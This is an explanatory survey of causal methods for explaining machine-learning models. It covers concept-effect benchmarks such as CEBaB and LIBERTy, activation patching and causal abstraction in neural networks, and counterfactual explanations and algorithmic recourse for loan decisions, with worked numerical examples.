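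Suppose a classifier's "chicken" score is 0.2 + 0.5*A*, where *A* is 1 if the photograph shows a chicken. The concept *C* is a farmyard. Chickens appear in 80% of the photographs with a farmyard and in 20% of those without one. The average scores are

- with a farmyard: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60
- without a farmyard: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

The correlational difference is 0.30. But adding or removing farmyards without changing the animals changes no scores, because *C* does not appear in the formula, so the causal concept effect is 0. An auditor who compared the two averages would wrongly fail the classifier, which ignores the background.

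The effect of zero assumes that the animals stay the same when a farmyard is added. If farmyards cause chickens to be present, and this explains the whole link between them, then adding a farmyard and letting the chickens change too raises the average score by 0.30. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this fails for concepts that exclude each other. Some later researchers instead let a change in one concept affect the concepts it influences. "Causal concept effect" can therefore refer to two different estimands, which correspond to the lender's two requirements about health.

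### Bars and bathrooms

Goyal and colleagues checked their measure on images they had made so that they could calculate a concept's exact effect. In one set, each picture contained a red or green bar, and a network classified the bar as horizontal or vertical. They could redraw any bar in the other colour and record the change in the output. In another set, they pasted the same cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and a network classified each photograph as one or the other.

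They also trained a variational autoencoder to produce images from a class label, a concept label and a random code. Changing the concept label while keeping the other two fixed gives a pair of images that should differ only in the concept.

| Concept and how often it appears in each class | Exact effect | Estimate from generated pairs | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
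| Red: 99% of horizontal bars, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object: 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The generated pairs gave estimates close to the exact effect, while ConExp overstated it every time. The TCAV scores are shares of images, so they are not on the same scale as the other columns. Even so, a high TCAV score does not show that a network relies on a concept, since the first network did not use colour and still scored 0.76.

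These were easy cases for the generative model, with simple bars and a single object that always had the same size and position. A second version of the method encodes a real image and then switches its concept. An auditor would need this version to study particular photographs, but in the two 99% cases it found only about half the exact effect.

### Changing only the concept

Every estimate of a concept's effect depends on an edit, and an edit can change more than the concept. Drawing or pasting the concept into an image gives the most control. But a pasted dog covers part of the room behind it and may have unnaturally sharp edges, so the effect measured for that cut-out in that position may not hold for dogs in general.

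A generative model can make more natural edits, but Goyal and colleagues warn that their model might add cars when asked for bicycles, just as FIDO's model would tend to put farmyards behind chickens. They propose two checks. Switching the class itself, such as turning a 3 into a 7 for a digit classifier, should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless label should have none. Their model passed both, with an effect of 0.003 for the meaningless label. Failing a check would suggest that the estimates are badly wrong, but a model that passes both may still add cars to pictures of bicycles.

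For text, people can write the edits, but someone asked to make the food in a review sound terrible may also make the whole review angrier or longer. Language models can write the edits much more cheaply, with similar side effects. *RATE* (2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It uses another language model to rewrite texts with one attribute changed, then rewrite them again to change the attribute back. If the rewrites affected only that attribute, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not. This test needs no perfect edit for comparison, but it can miss a side effect that the second rewrite undoes.

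### Fifteen thousand restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of concept-based explanations against human-written counterfactual texts in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them. Each rewrite had to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave everything else as it was. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people then judged every aspect of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most judges agreed that the target aspect had changed as intended.

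Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect form a pair, *x* and *x*′. The difference in the model's output, *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), is the effect of the change on that one review. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing *x*′, and its error is

average over all pairs of Dist( *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), the method's estimate )

The output is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating, and the researchers measured the distance between the actual and predicted changes in three ways. If an edit moves 0.6 of the probability from four stars to two, and a method predicts a move of only 0.2, the cosine distance is zero because it compares only directions. The other two measures take size into account and each give an error of about 0.57.

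To estimate how the model's output would change if the food in a review were bad, the simple baseline picked another real review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and compared the model's outputs for the two. For a BERT language model trained to predict star ratings, it was the best method overall. Only two others matched it on any measure: INLP, which erases traces of a concept from the network's internal numbers, and S-Learner, which fits a simple model that predicts the output from the concept labels. TCAV, ConExp and a Shapley-value method for concepts did worse.

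The result counts less against TCAV because the methods had different information. The baseline and S-Learner were given both the specific change and estimated labels for all four aspects. TCAV was given neither, so it could not distinguish between a change from good food to bad food and a change from good food to no mention of food. But an auditor usually has a particular change in mind, and a method that can't take it into account is of limited use to her.

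Although the baseline is simple, it also uses causal reasoning. It matches reviews on the other three aspects so that it compares like with like, just as the doctor did by splitting her patients by severity. CausaLM, another of the tested methods, also tries to control for confounding, but it performed worse than the baseline. CausaLM trains a new network from which the concept is missing, whereas the baseline queries the original network. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this close connection to the original may explain the baseline's success.

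People rated both versions of each review, so the pairs also show how each aspect affects readers' ratings. The table gives the average rise in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The four aspects have the same order in both sets of figures, which Abraham and colleagues describe as well aligned. But the model reacts to service about 45% more strongly than readers do. That difference would be evidence against the model meeting a requirement to weigh each aspect as readers do.

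### Simulated job applicants

Gat and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the counterfactual reviews, and on CEBaB this worked better than matching. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, think that the test favoured this approach. People and language models both change a concept by editing a few phrases, so a language model can score well by imitating human editors, even though someone who had eaten a bad meal might have written a quite different review.

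Their alternative is to build a small simulated world and generate the texts from it. *LIBERTy* has three datasets: personal statements by job applicants, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and forum posts by people describing symptoms. Each dataset has a structural causal model with at least eight concepts. To make a text and its counterfactual, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They draw values for the concepts from the causal model, along with a persona and a template for the text.
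2. The language model GPT-4o writes a text from these values, with its randomness switched off.
3. They set one concept to a new value and use the equations to update the concepts it influences, keeping all the outside influences as they were.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again, with the same persona and template.

The researchers then explained five models, three of which they had trained on the simulated texts. The first column of figures below shows the average error in the estimated effects. The second shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on an output. Guessing would score about 0.5.

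| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching texts on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching texts on general similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the network (symptoms dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

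Matching again performed best, and ranking effects using a language model's edits was no better than guessing. But how far the best method led depended on the model being explained. Its error was only 0.16 for a DeBERTa classifier, which was the same type of network as the one used for matching and was trained on the same task. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, only slightly better than the 0.53 for matching on predicted labels.

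Even the best methods made mistakes that would matter in an audit. The three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, which would have misled an auditor checking for racial bias.

Language-model edits did poorly partly because of the choice of estimand. In the simulated job market, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender therefore changes her career as well, and the reference effect includes the model's response to the new career. An edit that changes only gender leaves that response out. Toker and colleagues told the language model which concepts could change as a result, but it still had to infer how they would change in an invented world. If the requirement is that a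 screening model must not respond to signs of gender in an application, the edit that changes only gender is the right one.

Toker and colleagues argue that the simulated world need not resemble the real one, because they are measuring the behaviour of the explained model. This is reasonable for comparing methods on equal terms, but it doesn't make the measured effects valid for real applicants, since those effects depend on the simulated links between gender and careers and on how GPT-4o writes. If GPT-4o gives applicants of one race more confident prose, the explained model's response to that prose counts as an effect of race.

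The datasets can also show how strongly a model reacts to each concept. In general, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on the simulated texts, reacted less to race, gender and age than the trained models did. Toker and colleagues believe the developers caused this by training the models to avoid bias. Another possible reason is that neither model had a chance to learn the simulated links. In the interviews with nurses, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models.

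### What if she had grey hair?

For photographs, Bjøru and colleagues proposed a framework in December 2025 that combines a causal model of the concepts with edits of the image. It has three parts:

- the classifier that someone wants to explain
- a generator that turns a list of concepts, plus everything else in the picture, into an image
- a structural causal model of how the concepts influence one another

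One measure of whether a classifier relies on a concept is the probability of sufficiency. For grey hair, this is the probability that a person without grey hair whom the classifier labels "young" would be labelled "old" if their hair were grey. This measure is easier to connect to a decision than an average change in score, because it counts only changes that alter the label.

The framework was tested on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. One classifier predicted whether a person was young, and another whether the person was attractive. An existing network called StarGAN edited the photographs. Grey hair was enough to change the label from young to old in 31.8% of cases, and glasses in only 0.2%. The figure for grey hair was 58.0% among men and 18.1% among women, a difference worth investigating when checking the classifier for bias.

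The results for attractiveness disagree with TCAV. Arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Yet giving young people arched eyebrows changed the label from unattractive to attractive for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's scores reflect other concepts correlated with arched eyebrows. In their causal model, for example, makeup influences the eyebrows.

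The different measures may explain part of the gap, since a small step can raise nearly every score without pushing many over the threshold. They explain less well why removing arched eyebrows made 21.4% of the young men who had them "attractive", when in TCAV a small step away from arched eyebrows raised the score for only about 1% of men. Either TCAV's direction includes more than eyebrows, or StarGAN's edits do, or the classifier responds very differently to small steps and full edits.

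StarGAN's edits appear to be part of the problem. Adding a five o'clock shadow to young women made 13.9% of them "attractive", which stubble alone is unlikely to explain. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN represents only two ages, young and old, so its version of a person near the border can look younger than the original. They checked the edits by looking at samples. A stronger check would be to run each photograph through StarGAN without changing any concept and count how many labels change.

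The causal model matters when one concept influences others. In one example, adding makeup alone had a 0.353 probability of changing a young woman's classification to "attractive". The probability was 0.410 when the makeup could also affect the appearance of her nose and eyebrows. The data and the causal diagram did not determine this second figure exactly, but they limited it to between 0.401 and 0.442. For rare cases the range can extend from 0 to 1, so two causal models that fit the data equally well could lead to opposite explanations of the same decision.

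The diagram rests on doubtful choices. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to set the direction of many arrows, including one from gender to smiling, which they concede is probably not a direct influence. They also trained the classifier and StarGAN on the same photographs. If two attributes nearly always appear together in them and only one is on the list of concepts, StarGAN may learn to change both. The explanation would then attribute the unlisted attribute's effect to the listed concept. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing more concepts, but she has to think of them first.

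## Which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour?

Editing a model's input, such as a photograph or a job application, shows how the output changes but reveals little about the computation in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability intervene inside trained networks to find the parts responsible for a behaviour and describe what they compute. Their results could help with requirements that no list of test cases can fully cover. For example, if an engineer knew which component makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, she could look for requests that the component fails to detect, instead of trying thousands at random.

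### A causal model with known equations

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated a network as a structural causal model to measure the effects of its inputs. The same model also includes the network's internal units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats the layers and outputs as the model's variables, and the particular input and any random steps as the outside influences.

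Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's equations already provide all the low-level causal facts about it, but people still need to understand the higher-level principles behind its behaviour.

Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as a successful case of exact causal discovery. This is generous, because there is nothing left to discover about the individual units, and the simpler descriptions people want are rarely exact.

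### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the lender's case, health could affect the score directly or through employment. Causal mediation analysis makes the same split for routes inside a network. Let *x* be an input and *x*′ a changed version of it. The unit under study, the mediator, has activation *M*(*x*) when the network receives *x*. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the output when the network receives *x* but the engineer fixes the unit at *m*. Then

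- total effect = *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))
- direct effect = *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))
- indirect effect = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

Suppose a lender's network computes a score of 0.3*x* + 0.5*m*, where *x* is the employment entry and *m* is the value of a unit that copies it. Changing *x* from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.8. If *m* is held at 0, the same change raises the score by only 0.3, which is the direct effect. If *x* stays at 0 and *m* is set to 1, the score rises by 0.5, which is the indirect effect.

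The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the score were *x* × *m*, the total effect would be 1, but the direct and indirect effects would both be zero, because the score rises only when *x* and *m* are both 1. A unit with an indirect effect of zero may therefore still play a part in producing the score.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching is the usual way to measure an indirect effect in a network. The engineer runs the network on two inputs, saves an activation from one run, and copies it into the other. If the output changes, that activation affects the output in that setting.

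Ablation, a simpler alternative, sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average. The unit may never have an activation of zero on real inputs, which raises the same problem as a grey patch on a photograph. An activation copied from another run does occur naturally, but it may never occur alongside the other activations in the run it is copied into.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used such interventions in a now-classic study of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They gave it sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which should end with "Anna". The network has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 heads by copying activations from sentences with other names, and sorted these heads into seven groups. Some heads detect the repeated name, some reduce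 attention to it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Such a subset of a network, with the connections between its parts, is called a circuit. When the researchers replaced activations outside this circuit with averages, it kept 87% of the full network's preference for the correct name.

When the researchers switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that had done little before started copying it instead.

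### Two units with the same job

Backup units are a problem for this kind of test. Suppose a network has two units, *a* and *b*, that both copy the input *x*, and its output is max(*a*, *b*). When *x* = 1, the output is 1. Setting only one of the units to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies a 1. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0.

One null result doesn't show that a unit is uninvolved. If two units alone determine a network's output and each can compensate for the loss of the other, an engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

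If she patches in the opposite direction, starting with *x* = 0 and copying *a* from the run with *x* = 1, the output rises to 1. So *a* is sufficient for the output but not necessary. If the output were min(*a*, *b*) instead, removing either unit would lower it, but copying in just one would not raise it.

Even testing in both directions can miss units that matter. Suppose three units each copy a binary input *x*, and the output is their majority value. Changing one unit from 1 to 0 when *x* = 1, or from 0 to 1 when *x* = 0, doesn't change the output because the other two units still agree. Every test of a single unit therefore finds no effect, even though the three units together determine the output.

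Testing every combination of parts would be safe, but 144 attention heads have more than 10⁴³ combinations, so search methods tend to score parts individually. In the network with two copies, a search that removed units one at a time would drop whichever of *a* and *b* it tested first and then have to keep the other. Either result would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

### When does a simple algorithm describe a network?

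A circuit shows where a computation happens, but an engineer also wants to know what the circuit computes. Researchers have long tried to replace networks with simpler machines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from 1992 in which Giles and colleagues sorted the internal activity of a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, into a small set of states. They could then describe the network as a machine that moves between these states.

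Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher writes down the algorithm and assigns a set of the network's units to each of the algorithm's variables. The description is correct if intervening on the variables and making the corresponding interventions on the units always give matching results.

The main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results.

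To test whether a network works this way, the researchers use interchange interventions, which copy an internal state from a source input's run into a base input's run:

1. The base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Its first pair is equal and its second is not, so the answer is "false".
2. The source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), whose first pair is unequal.
3. In the algorithm, the researcher replaces the base's result for the first pair with the source's. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer becomes "true".
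4. In the network, she copies the activations of the units assigned to "first pair equal" from the source run into the base run. If the assignment is right, the network's answer must also change to "true".

A network could give the right answers and still fail this test. If it had memorised the answer for each set of four shapes, it might have no internal state representing "first pair equal" that could be copied.

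Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The network and the algorithm matched in every case. This is unsurprising because the network was built to match, but the example shows what a complete test involves.

In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own units. Suppose two units store the variables *A* and *B* as *A* + *B* and *A* − *B*. A base run with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0 has activations (1, 1), and a source run with *A* = 0 and *B* = 1 has (1, −1). Copying the first unit's activation from the source run into the base run changes nothing, and copying the second unit's changes both variables. To replace only *A*, the researcher has to convert the base activations into *A* and *B*, set *A* to its source value,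 and convert back, which gives (0, 0).

Distributed alignment search automates this step. It learns a rotation of the activations that makes the network's answers after interventions agree with the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that inspecting the weights of a network trained on the shapes task revealed nothing, but that the method found a rotation under which the algorithm was a valid abstraction of the network.

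Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for additional frameworks. Geiger and colleagues already allow for approximate abstraction. Their most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This share could average 99% even if the outputs never match on one rare type of input. Geiger and colleagues accept that for safety some inputs may need a perfectly faithful description while others don't, so whoever sets the requirement must also decide which interventions to include.

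### Does the evidence reach the level of the claim?

In "Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often claim more than these tests can show. They want researchers to name the estimand in every study, then check whether the evidence is on the same level of Pearl's hierarchy (association, intervention or counterfactual) as the claim.

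The running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. She can't say that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she has shown an effect on the tested prompts. She hasn't shown that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, or that it will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. At the counterfactual level, she takes one prompt that the model wrongly answered and asks which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that prompt but may not hold for others.

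The table applies their comparison to three common methods. Probing trains a small classifier to read a concept from the activations. Automatic description uses a language model to describe what makes a feature (a pattern of activations) appear. Circuit discovery looks for the part of the network responsible for a behaviour.

| Method | What readers may take it to show | What the evidence supports | Level of evidence |
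|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The model computes with this concept | The concept is readable from the activations | Association |
| Automatic feature descriptions | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

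Automatic descriptions of features are the weakest support for a requirement. A feature can be reliably active in texts about violence without influencing what the model writes, and Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions scored well even for networks with random weights. Circuit discovery does involve interventions, but on a limited set of prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, they place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, though they accept that many researchers may use the word out of habit. The figure is therefore a measure of how easily the wording could mislead a reader rather than of how many findings are wrong.

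Joshi and colleagues' scheme is less convincing at the top level. They call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", but an engineer can test such a claim about a given prompt by changing a frozen network's activations and running the prompt again. It is harder to interpret the changed activations, rule out other mechanisms, and predict what will happen with the next prompt. They discuss all three problems, but none is a counterfactual about a single case.

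Some researchers doubt that this much precision is necessary. Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks, whatever it reveals about a network's true structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. Their examples are edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. This reply is persuasive for an auditor whose requirement extends beyond the test task, but good results on the task may be enough for an auditor whose requirement doesn't.

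### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Ruling out other explanations is difficult even in a network small enough to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

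The researchers first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched their intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways. So the stricter, interventional test greatly reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

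As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation.

The network with two copies of *x* has two perfect circuits, one through *a* and one through *b*. Both correctly show that one copy is enough, but it would be wrong to call either the only mechanism. Explanations that attribute different algorithms to the network conflict more seriously, because they give different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

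Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that tiny networks trained on a single function may be unusual. Some evidence supports this. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so the total for the whole network is unknown. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should show why.

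Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. In these experiments, that did not narrow the explanations to one, and having an extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation that describes an entirely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

A third reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. An earlier dispute centred on this point. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can switch on a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so that the network responds as predicted but for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. This is a fair defence if control is the goal. It doesn't help an auditor who must find out whether the model uses a forbidden feature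 in normal operation, because the dormant pathway affects nothing until someone intervenes.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

Geiger and colleagues allowed any reversible conversion between activations and variables because they worried that restricting abstraction to rotations of the activations would exclude meaningful structure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawback of allowing any such conversion.

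With unrestricted conversions, any algorithm for a task can be proved to be an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can. Interventions may use only states that come from actual inputs or from other such interventions.

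If a layer preserves the whole input, a flexible enough conversion can recover that input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The conversion then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The researchers tested this on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. They used four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible conversion, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they could not have learned the algorithm despite the perfect score.

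Results were similar on the shapes task with numbers in place of shapes. With rotations, the algorithm's steps were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network carried out the computation. With flexible conversions, this difference disappeared. An untrained network scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The experiments also show that the proof doesn't fully describe what happens in practice. One algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed near 50% under every conversion. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to conversions that weren't powerful enough. More importantly, the flexible conversion failed when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

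Testing on new names in this way could become part of the standard procedure, as could comparing the results with those from an untrained network. If an algorithm aligns equally well with random weights, the alignment is not evidence of what training produced. Restricting the conversion to rotations also helps, since their accuracy followed the language model's own performance more closely. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they may themselves account for part of the score. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that networks store variables in this simple form, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally.

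### Inputs that nobody has tried

One intervention can be enough to show that a model violates a requirement covering every input, such as "the classifier must not label a photograph a chicken because of its background". If copying the internal state for "farmyard" into the run for a photograph of an empty lake changes the answer to "chicken", the background can determine the label. The engineer still has to check that the copied state represents only the farmyard, and that real farmyards produce the same effect.

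Showing that the classifier complies is much harder. The shapes network could be checked completely because it had only 81 possible inputs. A successful test on a sample of photographs supports a claim about similar photographs. If 3,000 photographs drawn at random from those the system receives produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that source is below 0.1%. This bound does not cover photographs from a camera installed somewhere new, or prompts written specifically to make a model fail.

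A network's equations stay the same for every input, but a circuit leaves out most of them. To extend a conclusion about the circuit to all inputs, the engineer has to show that the omitted parts can never alter the result. Tests on familiar inputs can't show this if some of those parts become active only on unfamiliar inputs.

The earlier classifier accepts either a beak or a farmyard. Suppose unit *a* detects the beak and unit *b* the farmyard. If every test photograph contains both or neither, the two units always give the same output, and each forms a perfect circuit on its own. An engineer who kept searching after finding the circuit through *a* would also find the one through *b*. She would then see that their predictions differ for a farmyard with no beak in it, and would know to test a photograph of that next.

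## What can a causal explanation tell someone affected by a decision?

Engineers can inspect a model's internals or rerun it thousands of times, but someone refused a loan usually gets only a letter. She may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before reapplying. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out these three aims and proposes counterfactual statements to serve them all. In its example, the lender refused an applicant because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her the loan if it had been £45,000.

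### The nearest successful application

Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program searches for a record *x*′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's own record *x* but gets a different decision:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*)

Here *h* is the model's decision and *d* measures the distance between two records. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, and the lender doesn't have to reveal it.

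Suppose a lender approves a loan when *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ is at least 100, where *x*₁ is annual income and *x*₂ is savings, both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 scores 90, so the lender refuses her. The lender would have approved her if her income had been 50 or her savings had been 30. The change in savings is smaller in pounds. But if incomes typically differ by 20 between applicants and savings by only 5, the income change is half a typical difference and the savings change is a whole one. A program that looks for the smallest change in those units would therefore report the income change.

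Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes to five students' data that would have given each an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one of these changes raised a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although US averages normally go no higher than about 4. When they measured each change against the typical variation in that feature, the method changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades.

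For the two Black students, the nearest record with an average prediction had a higher exam score and listed the student as white. If the network did not use race, changing that entry would only have added distance, so the search would not have changed it. The explanations are therefore good evidence that the network uses race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the network doesn't use it, because a record that differs only in other entries may have been closer.

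Most programs find a record that changes the decision, but they can't guarantee that it is the nearest one. An applicant who learns that another £10,000 would have been enough may have needed less. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results showing that finding the nearest record is NP-hard for most kinds of model, with exceptions such as decision trees. NP-hard means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

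### Correcting the record or changing the facts

Wachter and colleagues' definition keeps all other variables constant, and they deliberately left out a causal model. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that an important use of these explanations is to help people check their records for errors.

Keeping the other entries constant is the right way to check for errors. Suppose the applicant earns 50, but someone at the lender typed 40 by mistake. Correcting the income entry doesn't change the savings entry, so her score becomes 50 + 50 = 100 and she qualifies. How income affects savings is irrelevant because she is asking a model-level question.

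If she really earns 40 and wants to qualify next year, she is asking a world-level question, and her savings may not stay at 25 when her income changes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that researchers had treated descriptions of a different record as advice. They prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation produces the record it describes only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. If they do, she must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

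### Infer, intervene, predict

Algorithmic recourse means finding actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Suppose the applicant's savings follow the equation *x*₂ = 0.5*x*₁ + *u*, where *u* stands for everything else that affects her savings, such as gifts from relatives. Karimi and colleagues calculate the result of a pay rise in three steps, which they take from Pearl:

1. Abduction infers her background factors from her record. Since her income is 40 and her savings are 25, *u* = 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5.
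2. Action sets her income to a new value and leaves the equation for savings unchanged.
3. Prediction runs the equations with the same *u*. With an income of 45, her savings become 0.5 × 45 + 5 = 27.5, and her score becomes 45 + 55 = 100.

A pay rise of 5 is enough, half of what she would need if her savings stayed the same. She would also qualify, with a score of 110, if she followed the original advice and found a job paying 50. But she might have spent years looking for a larger rise than she needed.

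The original advice fails if better-paid jobs are in expensive cities and savings follow *x*₂ = −0.6*x*₁ + *u*. Her *u* is then 49, so raising her income to 50 reduces her savings to 19, and her score falls from 90 to 88. No pay rise can help her, because each extra thousand in income raises her score by 1 point directly but lowers it by 1.2 points through her savings.

| How savings respond to income | New income | New savings | Score | Decision |
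|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 50 | 25 | 100 | Approved |
| They rise by 0.5 for each 1 of income | 45 | 27.5 | 100 | Approved |
| They fall by 0.6 for each 1 of income | 50 | 19 | 88 | Refused |

Karimi and colleagues look for the cheapest set of actions *A* that changes the decision:

minimise cost(*A*) subject to *h*(F_A(F⁻¹(*x*))) ≠ *h*(*x*)

The function F computes a record from background factors, so applying F⁻¹ to the record recovers those factors, which is the abduction step. F_A is the same set of equations after the person has acted. The calculation assumes that no hidden common cause links the features and that the record determines the background factors exactly.

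A test of the method used a public German credit dataset, with each customer's gender, age, loan amount and repayment time. A model rated a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest record with a better rating belonged to a 38-year-old man, so the customer would have had to wait six years to match it. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the expected repayment time to 22 months. For 50 customers with unfavourable ratings, actions based on counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions with one model and 65% more with another.

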